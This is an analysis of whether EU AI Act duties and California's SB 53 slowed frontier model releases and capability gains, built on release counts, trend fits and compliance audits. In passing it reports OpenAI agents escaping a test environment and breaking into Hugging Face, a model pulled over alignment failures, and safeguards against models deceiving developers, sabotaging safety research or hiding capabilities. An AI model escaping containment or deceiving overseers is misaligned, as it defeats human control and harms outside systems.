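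|ln r| = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/31 + 1/(31r)).

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The solution is r ≈ 0.39, so releases would have to fall by about 60%, from 31 a year to about 12. For the shorter SB 53 windows, with 24 releases in the baseline, the required fall is closer to two thirds.

The test would often miss smaller falls. It would detect a halving of releases about six times in ten, and a fall of a quarter less than one time in five. Detecting a fall of a quarter with 80% power would require about 220 releases in the baseline period, or roughly seven years of data both before and after the cutoff at the earlier pace. A uniform delay of 15 days would be even harder to detect.

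The total rose from 31 release events to 36 in the last year, so a fall of 60% against the previous year is very unlikely. But regulatory drag means fewer releases than there would have been without the laws, and that number may have been well above 31. The table has 17 release events from these five developers in the year to 1 August 2024, so the total rose by 14 the following year. If it had risen by another 14 in the last year, it would have reached 45, and the actual 36 would be 20% lower.

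This is the best argument in the counts that the laws slowed releases, but it is weak. The 17 is probably too low, because the table has no xAI model before December 2024, although xAI launched its first Grok model in November 2023. The growth factor in the second year was 0.64 times that in the first, but the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.58, so chance could explain the whole change. The shortfall also depends on counting snapshots. Counting only events that brought at least one new model name gives 15, 24 and 35, an increase of 9 and then 11. Developers could have hidden a slowdown by relabelling snapshots as new models in 2026, but that would have brought them more paperwork.

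### The empty January of 2026

Epoch's table lists no releases from the five developers between 17 December 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3 Flash, and 5 February 2026. SB 53 took effect two weeks into this 50-day gap, so on a chart it looks as though the law stopped releases.

The previous winter had a similar gap of 35 days, from 17 December 2024 to 21 January 2025. The winter before that had one of 43 days, from 13 December 2023 to 25 January 2024. Neither law applied to these models in those winters, so only the extra week or two of the 50-day gap needs explaining.

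Chance could easily explain a 50-day gap. If 36 releases a year were spread at random, the average interval would be about ten days, but roughly one year in five would contain an interval of 50 days or more. The year-end holidays make a long interval more likely in January. The gap may also be partly due to how the table counts releases. OpenAI made GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.2, available through its API on 14 January, and counting that date as a release splits the 50 days into 28 and 22.

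Releases in February 2026 made up for the shortfall in January. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on 5 February, Anthropic and xAI on 17 February, and Google on 19 February. January and February together had five release events in 2026, the same number as in 2025. This rules out a lasting stop, but developers may have delayed launches by a few weeks while they prepared their first reports under SB 53, since launches that slipped from January into February would produce the same pattern.

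Another possible explanation for the lack of releases in January is that developers launched early, before the reports were due. They made 8 releases in the 94 days from the signing of SB 53 to the end of 2025, compared with 6 on the same dates in 2024. But a rush should have been strongest in December, when they made 2 releases, compared with 4 a year earlier.

A similar gap followed the start of the EU duties. After GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the five developers released no models in the table for 43 days, until xAI's Grok 4 Fast on 19 September. In 2024, they released none for 37 days from 6 August.

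### Launches just after the EU deadline

Launches did not cluster before 2 August 2025, even though the EU gave models already on its market before that date two extra years to comply. The five developers made 8 releases in the three months before the deadline and 8 in the three months after. The same periods in 2024 had 7 and 5. Four of the 8 releases before the deadline were Google snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both been available since the spring. Only 4 releases before the deadline had a new model name, compared with 7 after. The only release in July 2025, the last full month before the deadline, was xAI's Grok 4.

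The releases just after the deadline fit even less well with a rush to beat it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI launched its gpt-oss models the same day and GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI could have gained a two-year grace period for GPT-5, its flagship model, by launching it a week earlier. Either it couldn't have the model ready by then or it didn't think the exemption was worth the effort.

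The other two launches are weaker evidence. Opus 4.1 was a small step from Claude Opus 4, which had been on sale since May, so Anthropic may have regarded the two as the same model for legal purposes. The gpt-oss models have public weights, so the lighter duties for open-source models may have applied to them. Neither explanation applies to GPT-5, the release for which the exemption would have been most useful.

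These three launches also strongly affect the main comparison because they fall in the "after" year by only a few days. Moving the dividing line one week later, to 9 August, changes the counts from 31 before and 36 after to 33 before and 34 after. This almost removes the apparent rise but does not turn it into a fall. The later line is more appropriate if developers settled these launches before the law could affect them.

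### Releases since EU enforcement began

Epoch's table lists three releases by the five developers after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026: Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, all released by 13 August. Most of the record for the autumn comes from the developers' own pages.

The dates of OpenAI's releases up to October come from its log. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the dates for the Gemini 4 models and for the arrival of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 on Google's cloud service. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 is on sale to individuals and businesses. The date for GPT-6.2 comes from TecAdmin (2026), a technology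 site whose list of November launches draws on the developers' announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 30 September | xAI | Grok 4.7 (preview on Google Cloud) |
| 7 October | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
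| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 26 October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

That makes 13 release events in 79 days. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and at least one new Muse model from Meta also came out between mid-August and mid-November, which brings the total to about 20 in the 109 days since 2 August. Epoch's table has 10 releases for the same period of 2025. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 12 major models between 7 October and 18 November, out of 44 in the year so far. Its figures are for models rather than launch days and leave out xAI.

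The figures of 10 and 20 do not show that releases doubled, because the 2025 figure includes only models with enough benchmark results for Epoch to score them, and the 2026 figure has no such filter. OpenAI's log allows a fairer comparison for one developer. It lists new language models on four days between 2 August and 18 November 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1). For the same dates in 2026, the log and the GPT-6.2 launch together give five such days.

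The count of five excludes models that only approved customers can use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, for biology research, on 30 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A strict count under SB 53's definition of deployment might include both models, which would raise the total to seven.

Google's dates raise a similar problem because they mark general availability. According to TecAdmin, cyber defenders had a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, so dating releases by first access would make that launch a couple of weeks earlier.

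The choice of end date also has a large effect. The table lists 8 releases from the start of September to 8 November, against 5 in Epoch's table for the same dates in 2025. By 18 November, the counts are 13 and 7. Impressions formed during a quiet spell are just as unreliable. On 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace" of releases. GPT-6 Astra came after an interval of 56 days, but OpenAI had already had intervals of 61, 56 and 65 days over the previous 13 months.

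Even with perfect dates, 109 days would be too short to detect anything but a very large drop. There were 10 releases in the same period of 2025, so a standard test could distinguish a drop from chance only if the count fell to 2 or fewer, and it clearly did not fall that far. A smaller effect could take much longer to appear, because most of the models released in autumn 2026 were in development before the Commission could fine anyone. If a developer became more cautious in August, the effect might be visible only in models due in 2027.

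## Did the capability frontier rise more slowly after the laws?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about as fast after August 2025 as before. But only five models raised the top score in the year before August 2025, and with a trend based on so few points, a loss of eight months of progress could go undetected. Release counts can't show whether progress slowed, because a developer can release models more often but improve them less each time.

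Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes successfully half the time.

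### Smaller steps, more often

A frontier record is a release that scores higher than every earlier model. The table lists the records since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. We calculated the gains, and the fitted lines and intervals further down.

| Date | Record | ECI | Gain over previous record |
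|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 |
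| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The frontier rose 17.5 points in the year before 2 August 2025 and 15.0 points in the year after, a slowdown of 14%. Measured by the number of records, progress sped up by 60%, from five records to eight, but the average gain per record fell from 3.5 points to 1.9.

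The slowdown comes entirely from counting o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. In Epoch AI's analysis, reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. The frontier rose at 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3-pro and at 15.0 points a year from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5.

Some records were also set by margins too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5 Pro's score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Counting only records that beat the previous one by at least a point leaves four before August 2025 and six after.

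More frequent releases can make progress look faster even when research has not sped up. If research advances by 14 points a year and developers release a new best model every six months, the best public model is on average three months old, or 3.5 points behind the research. With a new best model every month, the average lag falls to half a month, or 0.6 points. Switching from six-month to monthly releases therefore produces a one-time gain of about three points in the average public score. A law that made developers release less often would have the opposite effect, lowering the level of public models without slowing research.

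### Extending the trend from before the EU duties

An interrupted time series is a common way to estimate the effect of a law or a medical guideline. The analyst fits a trend to the data from before the event and extends it to estimate what would have happened without the event. The calculation for the EU date follows.

1. Count the days from 12 September 2024. The five early records fall on days 0, 96, 200, 216 and 271.
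2. Fit a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The result is ECI = 137.52 + 0.0395 × days, or 14.4 points a year.
3. Extend the line to 9 June 2026, which is day 635. The prediction is 162.6.
4. Compare it with the score of Claude Fable 5, the record set that day. The score is 162.5, about three days of progress short of the prediction.

So close a match looks like strong evidence that the EU duties cost nothing, but the prediction is much less certain than the match suggests. The five records miss their own line by about s = 1.26 points, after allowing for the two numbers estimated from them. The standard error for a new model on day x is

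s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Sxx),

where n is the number of records, x̄ is their average day (156.6), and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average (46,695). The three terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 4.9, giving a standard error of 3.1 points. With only five records, a 95% interval needs 3.18 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. The prediction is therefore 162.6 ± 9.9, or anything from 152.7 to 172.5.

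Most of that width comes from the third term. The records cover 271 days, and the line extends 364 days beyond them, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the forecast. The slope could be anywhere between 7.6 and 21.2 points a year.

At 14.4 points a year, 9.9 points is about eight months of progress. Without the laws, the frontier might have reached 172 by June 2026, which would mean they delayed progress by about eight months, but it might also have reached only 153. By Epoch's rough conversion, ten points is a fourfold difference in the length of task a model can handle.

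Fable 5's score of 162.5 is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model's safeguards led it to refuse some test questions or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its own index. If the same happened on the tests behind the ECI, the score understates what the underlying model can do.

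### A step down, or a change of slope

The forecast uses the eight later records only to check a single end point. Fitting a second line to all eight uses more of the data and separates two effects that a law might have.

If a law delays every model by the same number of days, the frontier drops below its old path and then rises at the same rate as before. A uniform delay of 15 days would lower the frontier by 0.6 points, which is half the usual scatter around the trend line. If a law causes delays that grow with each model, or leads developers to cancel models, the frontier rises more slowly.

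The later line rises 16.7 points a year, 2.2 more than the earlier one (95% interval −3.0 to 7.5). On 2 August 2025, the later line starts 1.7 points below the earlier line (interval 4.5 below to 1.0 above). Taken at face value, that gap is a delay of about six weeks, which the frontier then made up by rising faster.

The step comes from the autumn of 2025. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the 103 days between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This could reflect the EU duties, but there was a similar pause before they applied, when no model beat o1 for 104 days between December 2024 and March 2025. An immediate delay also fits poorly with GPT-5, which came out five days after the duties started and scored within half a point of the old trend.

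The forecast is tighter for California's law, SB 53, because nine records came out before it took effect on 1 January 2026. A line through those nine rises 13.1 points a year and predicts a score of 160.7 ± 3.6 for 9 June 2026. Fable 5 scored 1.8 points above the central forecast, which is about 1.8 points below the top of the range. If the line is the right counterfactual, SB 53 therefore lowered the frontier by at most about 1.8 points, or seven weeks of progress, in its first five months.

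The estimated loss depends heavily on that condition. The baseline already includes five months under the EU duties, and the forecast assumes that progress would otherwise have continued in a straight line. If research was speeding up in 2026, the frontier would have risen further without the laws than the forecast shows, and the loss could be larger.

The result also depends on the end date. No model beat Fable 5 in the rest of June, July or August, so the best public score on 31 August was still 162.5, about 2.7 points below Epoch's trend line. A test on that day would have suggested a slowdown. Part of that gap arises because the line runs through scores from the days when models set records, so the frontier always falls behind it between records.

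### Epoch's own trend

Epoch AI similarly finds that the frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This single trend line covers the periods before and after both legal dates, and all 13 record scores lie within about 2.2 points of it.

The line summarises the data well, but it doesn't test for an effect of the laws, because one line fitted across both periods averages out any change between them. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for breaks in the trend by fitting eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error in its predictions for models released over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping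 a single observation, or a short block of them, changed which curve predicted best.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best for the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch also repeated the analysis with straight lines between successive records, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

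This procedure was good at finding acceleration, which was its purpose, but poorly suited to finding a slowdown after the laws. Five of the eight curves can only bend upwards, and one is a single straight line. Another splits models by whether they reason, not by date. The last allows one break at the date that best fits the data, which would probably be that of the large change in 2024. The lack of any mention of August 2025 in Epoch's results therefore doesn't show that there was no slowdown then.

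Even the 2024 break is hard to date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, while the later one starts the faster trend in September. Since two reasonable methods differ by five months on when the speed nearly doubled, they are unlikely to distinguish a small change in August 2025 from one in January 2026.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues that the intervals on the index depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Epoch says that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The records set after August 2025 are all higher on the scale than the earlier ones, so a steady 14 points a year could mean that progress slowed if points are easier to gain there, or sped up if they are harder to gain.

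### The models of autumn 2026

Two launches in early September 2026 brought the frontier back to the trend. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's trend line was at 165.3 on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra.

The November models put the frontier about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend line. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the trend line was at 167.9 and the top of its 90% prediction interval was at 173.9. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174, and Zvi, in *AI #195*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index.

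Part of that lead may come from rescoring. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the edition of 1 September and 162 in Lee's figures, so the November scores may not be on quite the same scale as the line. A one-point shift would still leave most of the lead. But even 174 is within the range predicted for 9 November from the five records before the EU duties, which is 168.6 ± 12.5.

A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, while its software engineering score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. A rule that slowed progress in one skill might barely change the general score. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

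### Models that stay inside the company

The index covers models that outsiders can test and dates them by release. A transparency law acts mainly between when a developer finishes a model and when it releases it, but the index does not record when models were finished.

If that lag stays constant, the public frontier rises as fast as the internal one, but later. If the lag is growing, the public pace equals the internal pace multiplied by (1 − the growth of the lag, in years per year). In a hypothetical example, internal progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 19, while the lag grows by three months over the year. The public frontier then rises by 19 × 0.75, or about 14 points. Epoch's trend line would show no change, even though each model reached the public after a longer delay than the last.

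There is good evidence that companies' internal models are more capable than their released ones, but not of how much more. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described GPT-5.5 as about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly less so. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and Anthropic did not release Mythos publicly, so Epoch's frontier for that month includes only GPT-5.5. OpenAI held back a model of its own in the autumn, when it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures, according to Zvi's *AI #188*. Models that are never released are missing from the table, so they don't show up as low scores or late dates.

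The table also doesn't show withdrawals. The US government forced Anthropic to make Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The table still includes the 9 June record, although for a time the best model on sale was an older one.

OpenAI has published one measure, log-perplexity, that includes an internal model. Lower values mean a model predicts the next piece of text better. Parekh estimates from OpenAI's chart that log-perplexity is about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The drop from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model is larger than the drop from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. These values can't be converted into ECI points because log-perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning.

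Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR's figure for the trend is higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. That difference is hard to convert to Epoch's scale. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores. The two versions can also rank models differently. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* lists Anthropic's scores as 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, while Epoch ranks Fable 5 above Opus 5.

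To measure the lag between finishing a model and releasing it, researchers would need to know when each developer finished each model. Epoch's table gives only release dates, and a model can be in use before that date. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says that selected partners had been using a preview of Fable 5.2 for some time before its November launch.

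## By what route could a disclosure duty delay a release, and is there evidence that it did?

A duty to document and publish can delay a launch in several ways. The developer may have to finish the paperwork first, or move staff from other work to do it. It may have published safety rules that the new model does not yet meet. Its lawyers may ask for more time because they aren't sure what the law requires. There is little public evidence that any of this delayed a frontier model between August 2025 and November 2026, and better evidence that developers left some of the required work undone.

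### What supporters and opponents predicted

Meta came closest to predicting fewer frontier releases. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the AI Act and would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. His prediction was only about Europe, so it can't be tested with worldwide release dates.

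Earlier that month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause the Act for two years. They said the rules were unclear and overlapping, and feared that European industry would fall behind. Most of these companies buy AI rather than train frontier models, so their letter was mainly a prediction about European competitiveness. Mistral later signed the Code despite having asked for the pause.

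Opposition to California's SB 53 was milder. Meta and OpenAI first lobbied against the bill and then quietly accepted it, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's main request was that California treat companies that had signed the EU Code as compliant, so that they would not have to do the same paperwork twice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, other critics said the requirements were unduly burdensome and might slow innovation. That could mean fewer releases, but the claim is too vague to check.

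Warnings about SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, do not apply to SB 53. The earlier bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began training a model, and to undergo annual outside audits after that. Those duties could have delayed the model itself. The Future of Privacy Forum lists all of them among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53 in 2025.

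xAI objected to a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose their training data. In a lawsuit at the end of December 2025 it called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The harm it alleged was the loss of secrets, with no claim that its models would arrive later.

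Supporters of SB 53 expected little change in releases. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that it would legally require practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also expected the law to constrain developers very little, but considered this a fault. In its paper on SB 53, the group objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and no minimum standard for what a company promises. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

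A flat release count would therefore fit Anthropic's expectation and the advocates' criticism equally well. The law would cause no delay if developers were already doing the work, as Anthropic expects, or if it lets them avoid the work, as the advocates argue.

OpenAI's position changed after the law took effect. In August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter, for instance by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for a stricter law if the existing one were delaying its releases. But it also had its reputation to repair, because in July its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models.

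### Paperwork before launch

Paperwork delays a launch only if it is the last thing finished. Suppose testing a model takes six weeks and writing up the results takes two. If the writers work alongside the testers and finish two days after the last result, the report adds two days to the schedule.

The added time is even shorter for developers that already published system cards, because SB 53 accepts a complete card as the transparency report. These developers only have to add what their old cards left out and complete the legal review.

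A law can delay every release without making releases less frequent in the long run. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and a law adds 14 days of paperwork to each launch. If other staff keep working on the next model during the paperwork, the first interval under the law is 74 days and later ones are 60. If the same people must finish one launch before starting on the next, every interval is 74 days.

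| | No law | Paperwork alongside other work | Paperwork blocks the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | Day 60 | Day 74 | Day 74 |
| Second launch | Day 120 | Day 134 | Day 148 |
| Third launch | Day 180 | Day 194 | Day 222 |
| Lasting interval | 60 days | 60 days | 74 days |
| Launches in year one | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Launches in year two | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The middle column follows from simple subtraction. If the paperwork for launch n takes dₙ days after the model is ready, the interval between two launches is

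(days between the two models being ready) + dₙ − dₙ₋₁.

When every launch is delayed by the same 14 days, the last two terms cancel, except at the first launch under the law, because the launch before it had no delay.

A uniform delay would lengthen only one interval between releases for each developer. OpenAI's intervals in the year after the EU duties began ranged from 2 to 65 days, so an extra 14 days on one of them would look like ordinary variation.

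### Staff and other shared bottlenecks

A disclosure duty lowers the long-run release rate only when launches must share a scarce resource, such as the people who run dangerous-capability tests. Suppose researchers finish a new model every g days, and the testing and documentation team handles one launch at a time. If each launch takes the team w days and the law adds d days, the interval between launches settles at g or w + d, whichever is longer.

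If a developer releases a model every 60 days and its team needs 40 days per launch, adding 14 days of work would not delay releases, because the team would still finish in 54 days. If the developer releases a model every 30 days and the team needs 25 days per launch, the same addition would bring the work to 39 days and reduce launches from about 12 a year to about 9, a drop of 23%.

The fastest developers now release models at roughly that pace. Anthropic averaged 29 days between releases in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI averaged 35, by the newsletter count described earlier. The same paperwork that did not delay their releases in 2024 could have done so by 2026.

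Developers can widen the bottleneck, though, by hiring more evaluators or writing one document for several models. Google, for example, publishes one EU-required training-data summary for a whole model family. Developers do not generally publish how many people prepare these documents or what else those people would be doing, so there is no direct measure of staff diverted from research. Anthropic went from 3 release events to 11 in the year after the EU duties began, so no bottleneck kept it at its old pace, but it might have released even more without the law.

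### When a developer's own framework becomes law

SB 53 could cause a much longer delay through the safety framework that each large developer must publish and then follow. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how much they could contribute to serious harm. Fortune (2026) reported that, under this framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" in any risk area until it has put safeguards in place. Breaking that promise would have damaged OpenAI's reputation even before the law, but since 1 January 2026 it can also bring a penalty.

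A delay of this kind has no fixed length, because the developer has to wait until the safeguards work. It would affect the most capable models but not small ones. The total number of releases might therefore hardly change, even if the trend in the best score among available models flattened for a few months.

The law causes such a delay only if the developer would otherwise have broken its own rule. OpenAI had a framework years before SB 53, and a developer that holds a model back for safeguards in 2026 might have done the same in 2024. Some developers did hold models back in 2026, but that alone is not evidence that the law caused the delays.

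Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer can also drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The law sets no minimum for the original commitment either. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that fears being held to its commitments therefore has a reason to promise less or to use vague wording.

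### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this part of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

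OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, only proxy tests. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

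Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

OpenAI released the model without these particular safeguards, so they did not delay it, whichever reading of the framework was correct. Either the framework did not require them for release, as OpenAI argued, or it did and OpenAI should have held the model back, as the Midas Project argued. OpenAI used other safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and these may have taken time to prepare. No public document gives the date the model would have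 been ready without them.

The dispute over the same safeguards returned in July 2026, when experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented them for models it was using internally on a large scale. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* goes further, describing a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. However, the group's tracker looks for violations, so it would not include a release that was quietly delayed for two months because the framework required it. We therefore cannot use the pattern to estimate how often frameworks delay launches.

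### Legal caution

Uncertainty about what a rule requires can delay a company more than complying with it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a lawyer has reason to check each claim in a system card before publication. A careful company may also apply its strictest safeguards to a model that might not need them.

OpenAI seems to have shown that second kind of caution with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it classed as High without proof. But OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so SB 53 isn't needed to explain the practice.

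The penalties give developers only a modest reason to delay a release. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as a large developer. The EU could not impose its larger fines until August 2026, so for most of the period the release counts cover, a developer that ignored the EU duties risked little more than criticism.

At least one model owner has publicly named the AI Act as a reason for withdrawing models. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from 2022, retired them partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. These models are far from the frontier, and retiring an old model does not delay a new one. But the case suggests that a law can reduce the number of models available without changing the number released.

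### Did developers do the required work?

Training-data summaries offer the clearest evidence on whether a disclosure duty delayed releases, because the EU requires providers to publish them and anyone can check whether they did. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) examined three major launches: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series. All three launched without a summary close to what the official template requires. OpenAI's entire account of GPT-5's training data was one sentence, whereas the template requires details such as the most heavily scraped web domains.

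OpenAI and Google had published similar short descriptions with earlier models, so the legal duty had changed almost nothing for them. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Open Future, a European policy organisation, suggests that they were putting off compliance until the Commission could enforce the rules in August 2026, but this is a guess about their motives. The developers did launch without the required summaries, so this duty is very unlikely to have delayed the three launches.

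Providers published more summaries as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group had found 39 summaries but evaluated only 38 of them, despite the title. It judged that another 20 models lacked one, not counting older models that have until 2027 to publish theirs. It graded most of the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them.

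These figures can't give a compliance rate, because one summary may cover a family of models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not have needed a second summary. The AI Accountability Lab counts the two models separately because it considers both to carry systemic risk, but it calls its analysis preliminary.

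The audit shows that a developer can nominally meet this duty with little effort. A summary that names no websites and covers several models takes far less work than the one the template describes, and is less likely to delay a release.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a much broader study, searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act. It covered all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created there up to 2 September 2026. The search looked for four terms, including "AI Act" and the regulation's number, in description pages, discussions and the notes that accompany file changes. Two people then read and labelled every match, agreeing on 96% before discussing the rest.

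Many of the search results were false matches. The search term "AIA", for example, is also the code for Arosi, a language. Removing the false matches left 1,394 cards out of more than 4.2 million (0.033%), along with 41 discussions and 132 notes on changes. Of the 1,012 model cards that mentioned the Act, 94% made a brief statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners claimed to comply, and others told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. Few explained how they had met the rules.

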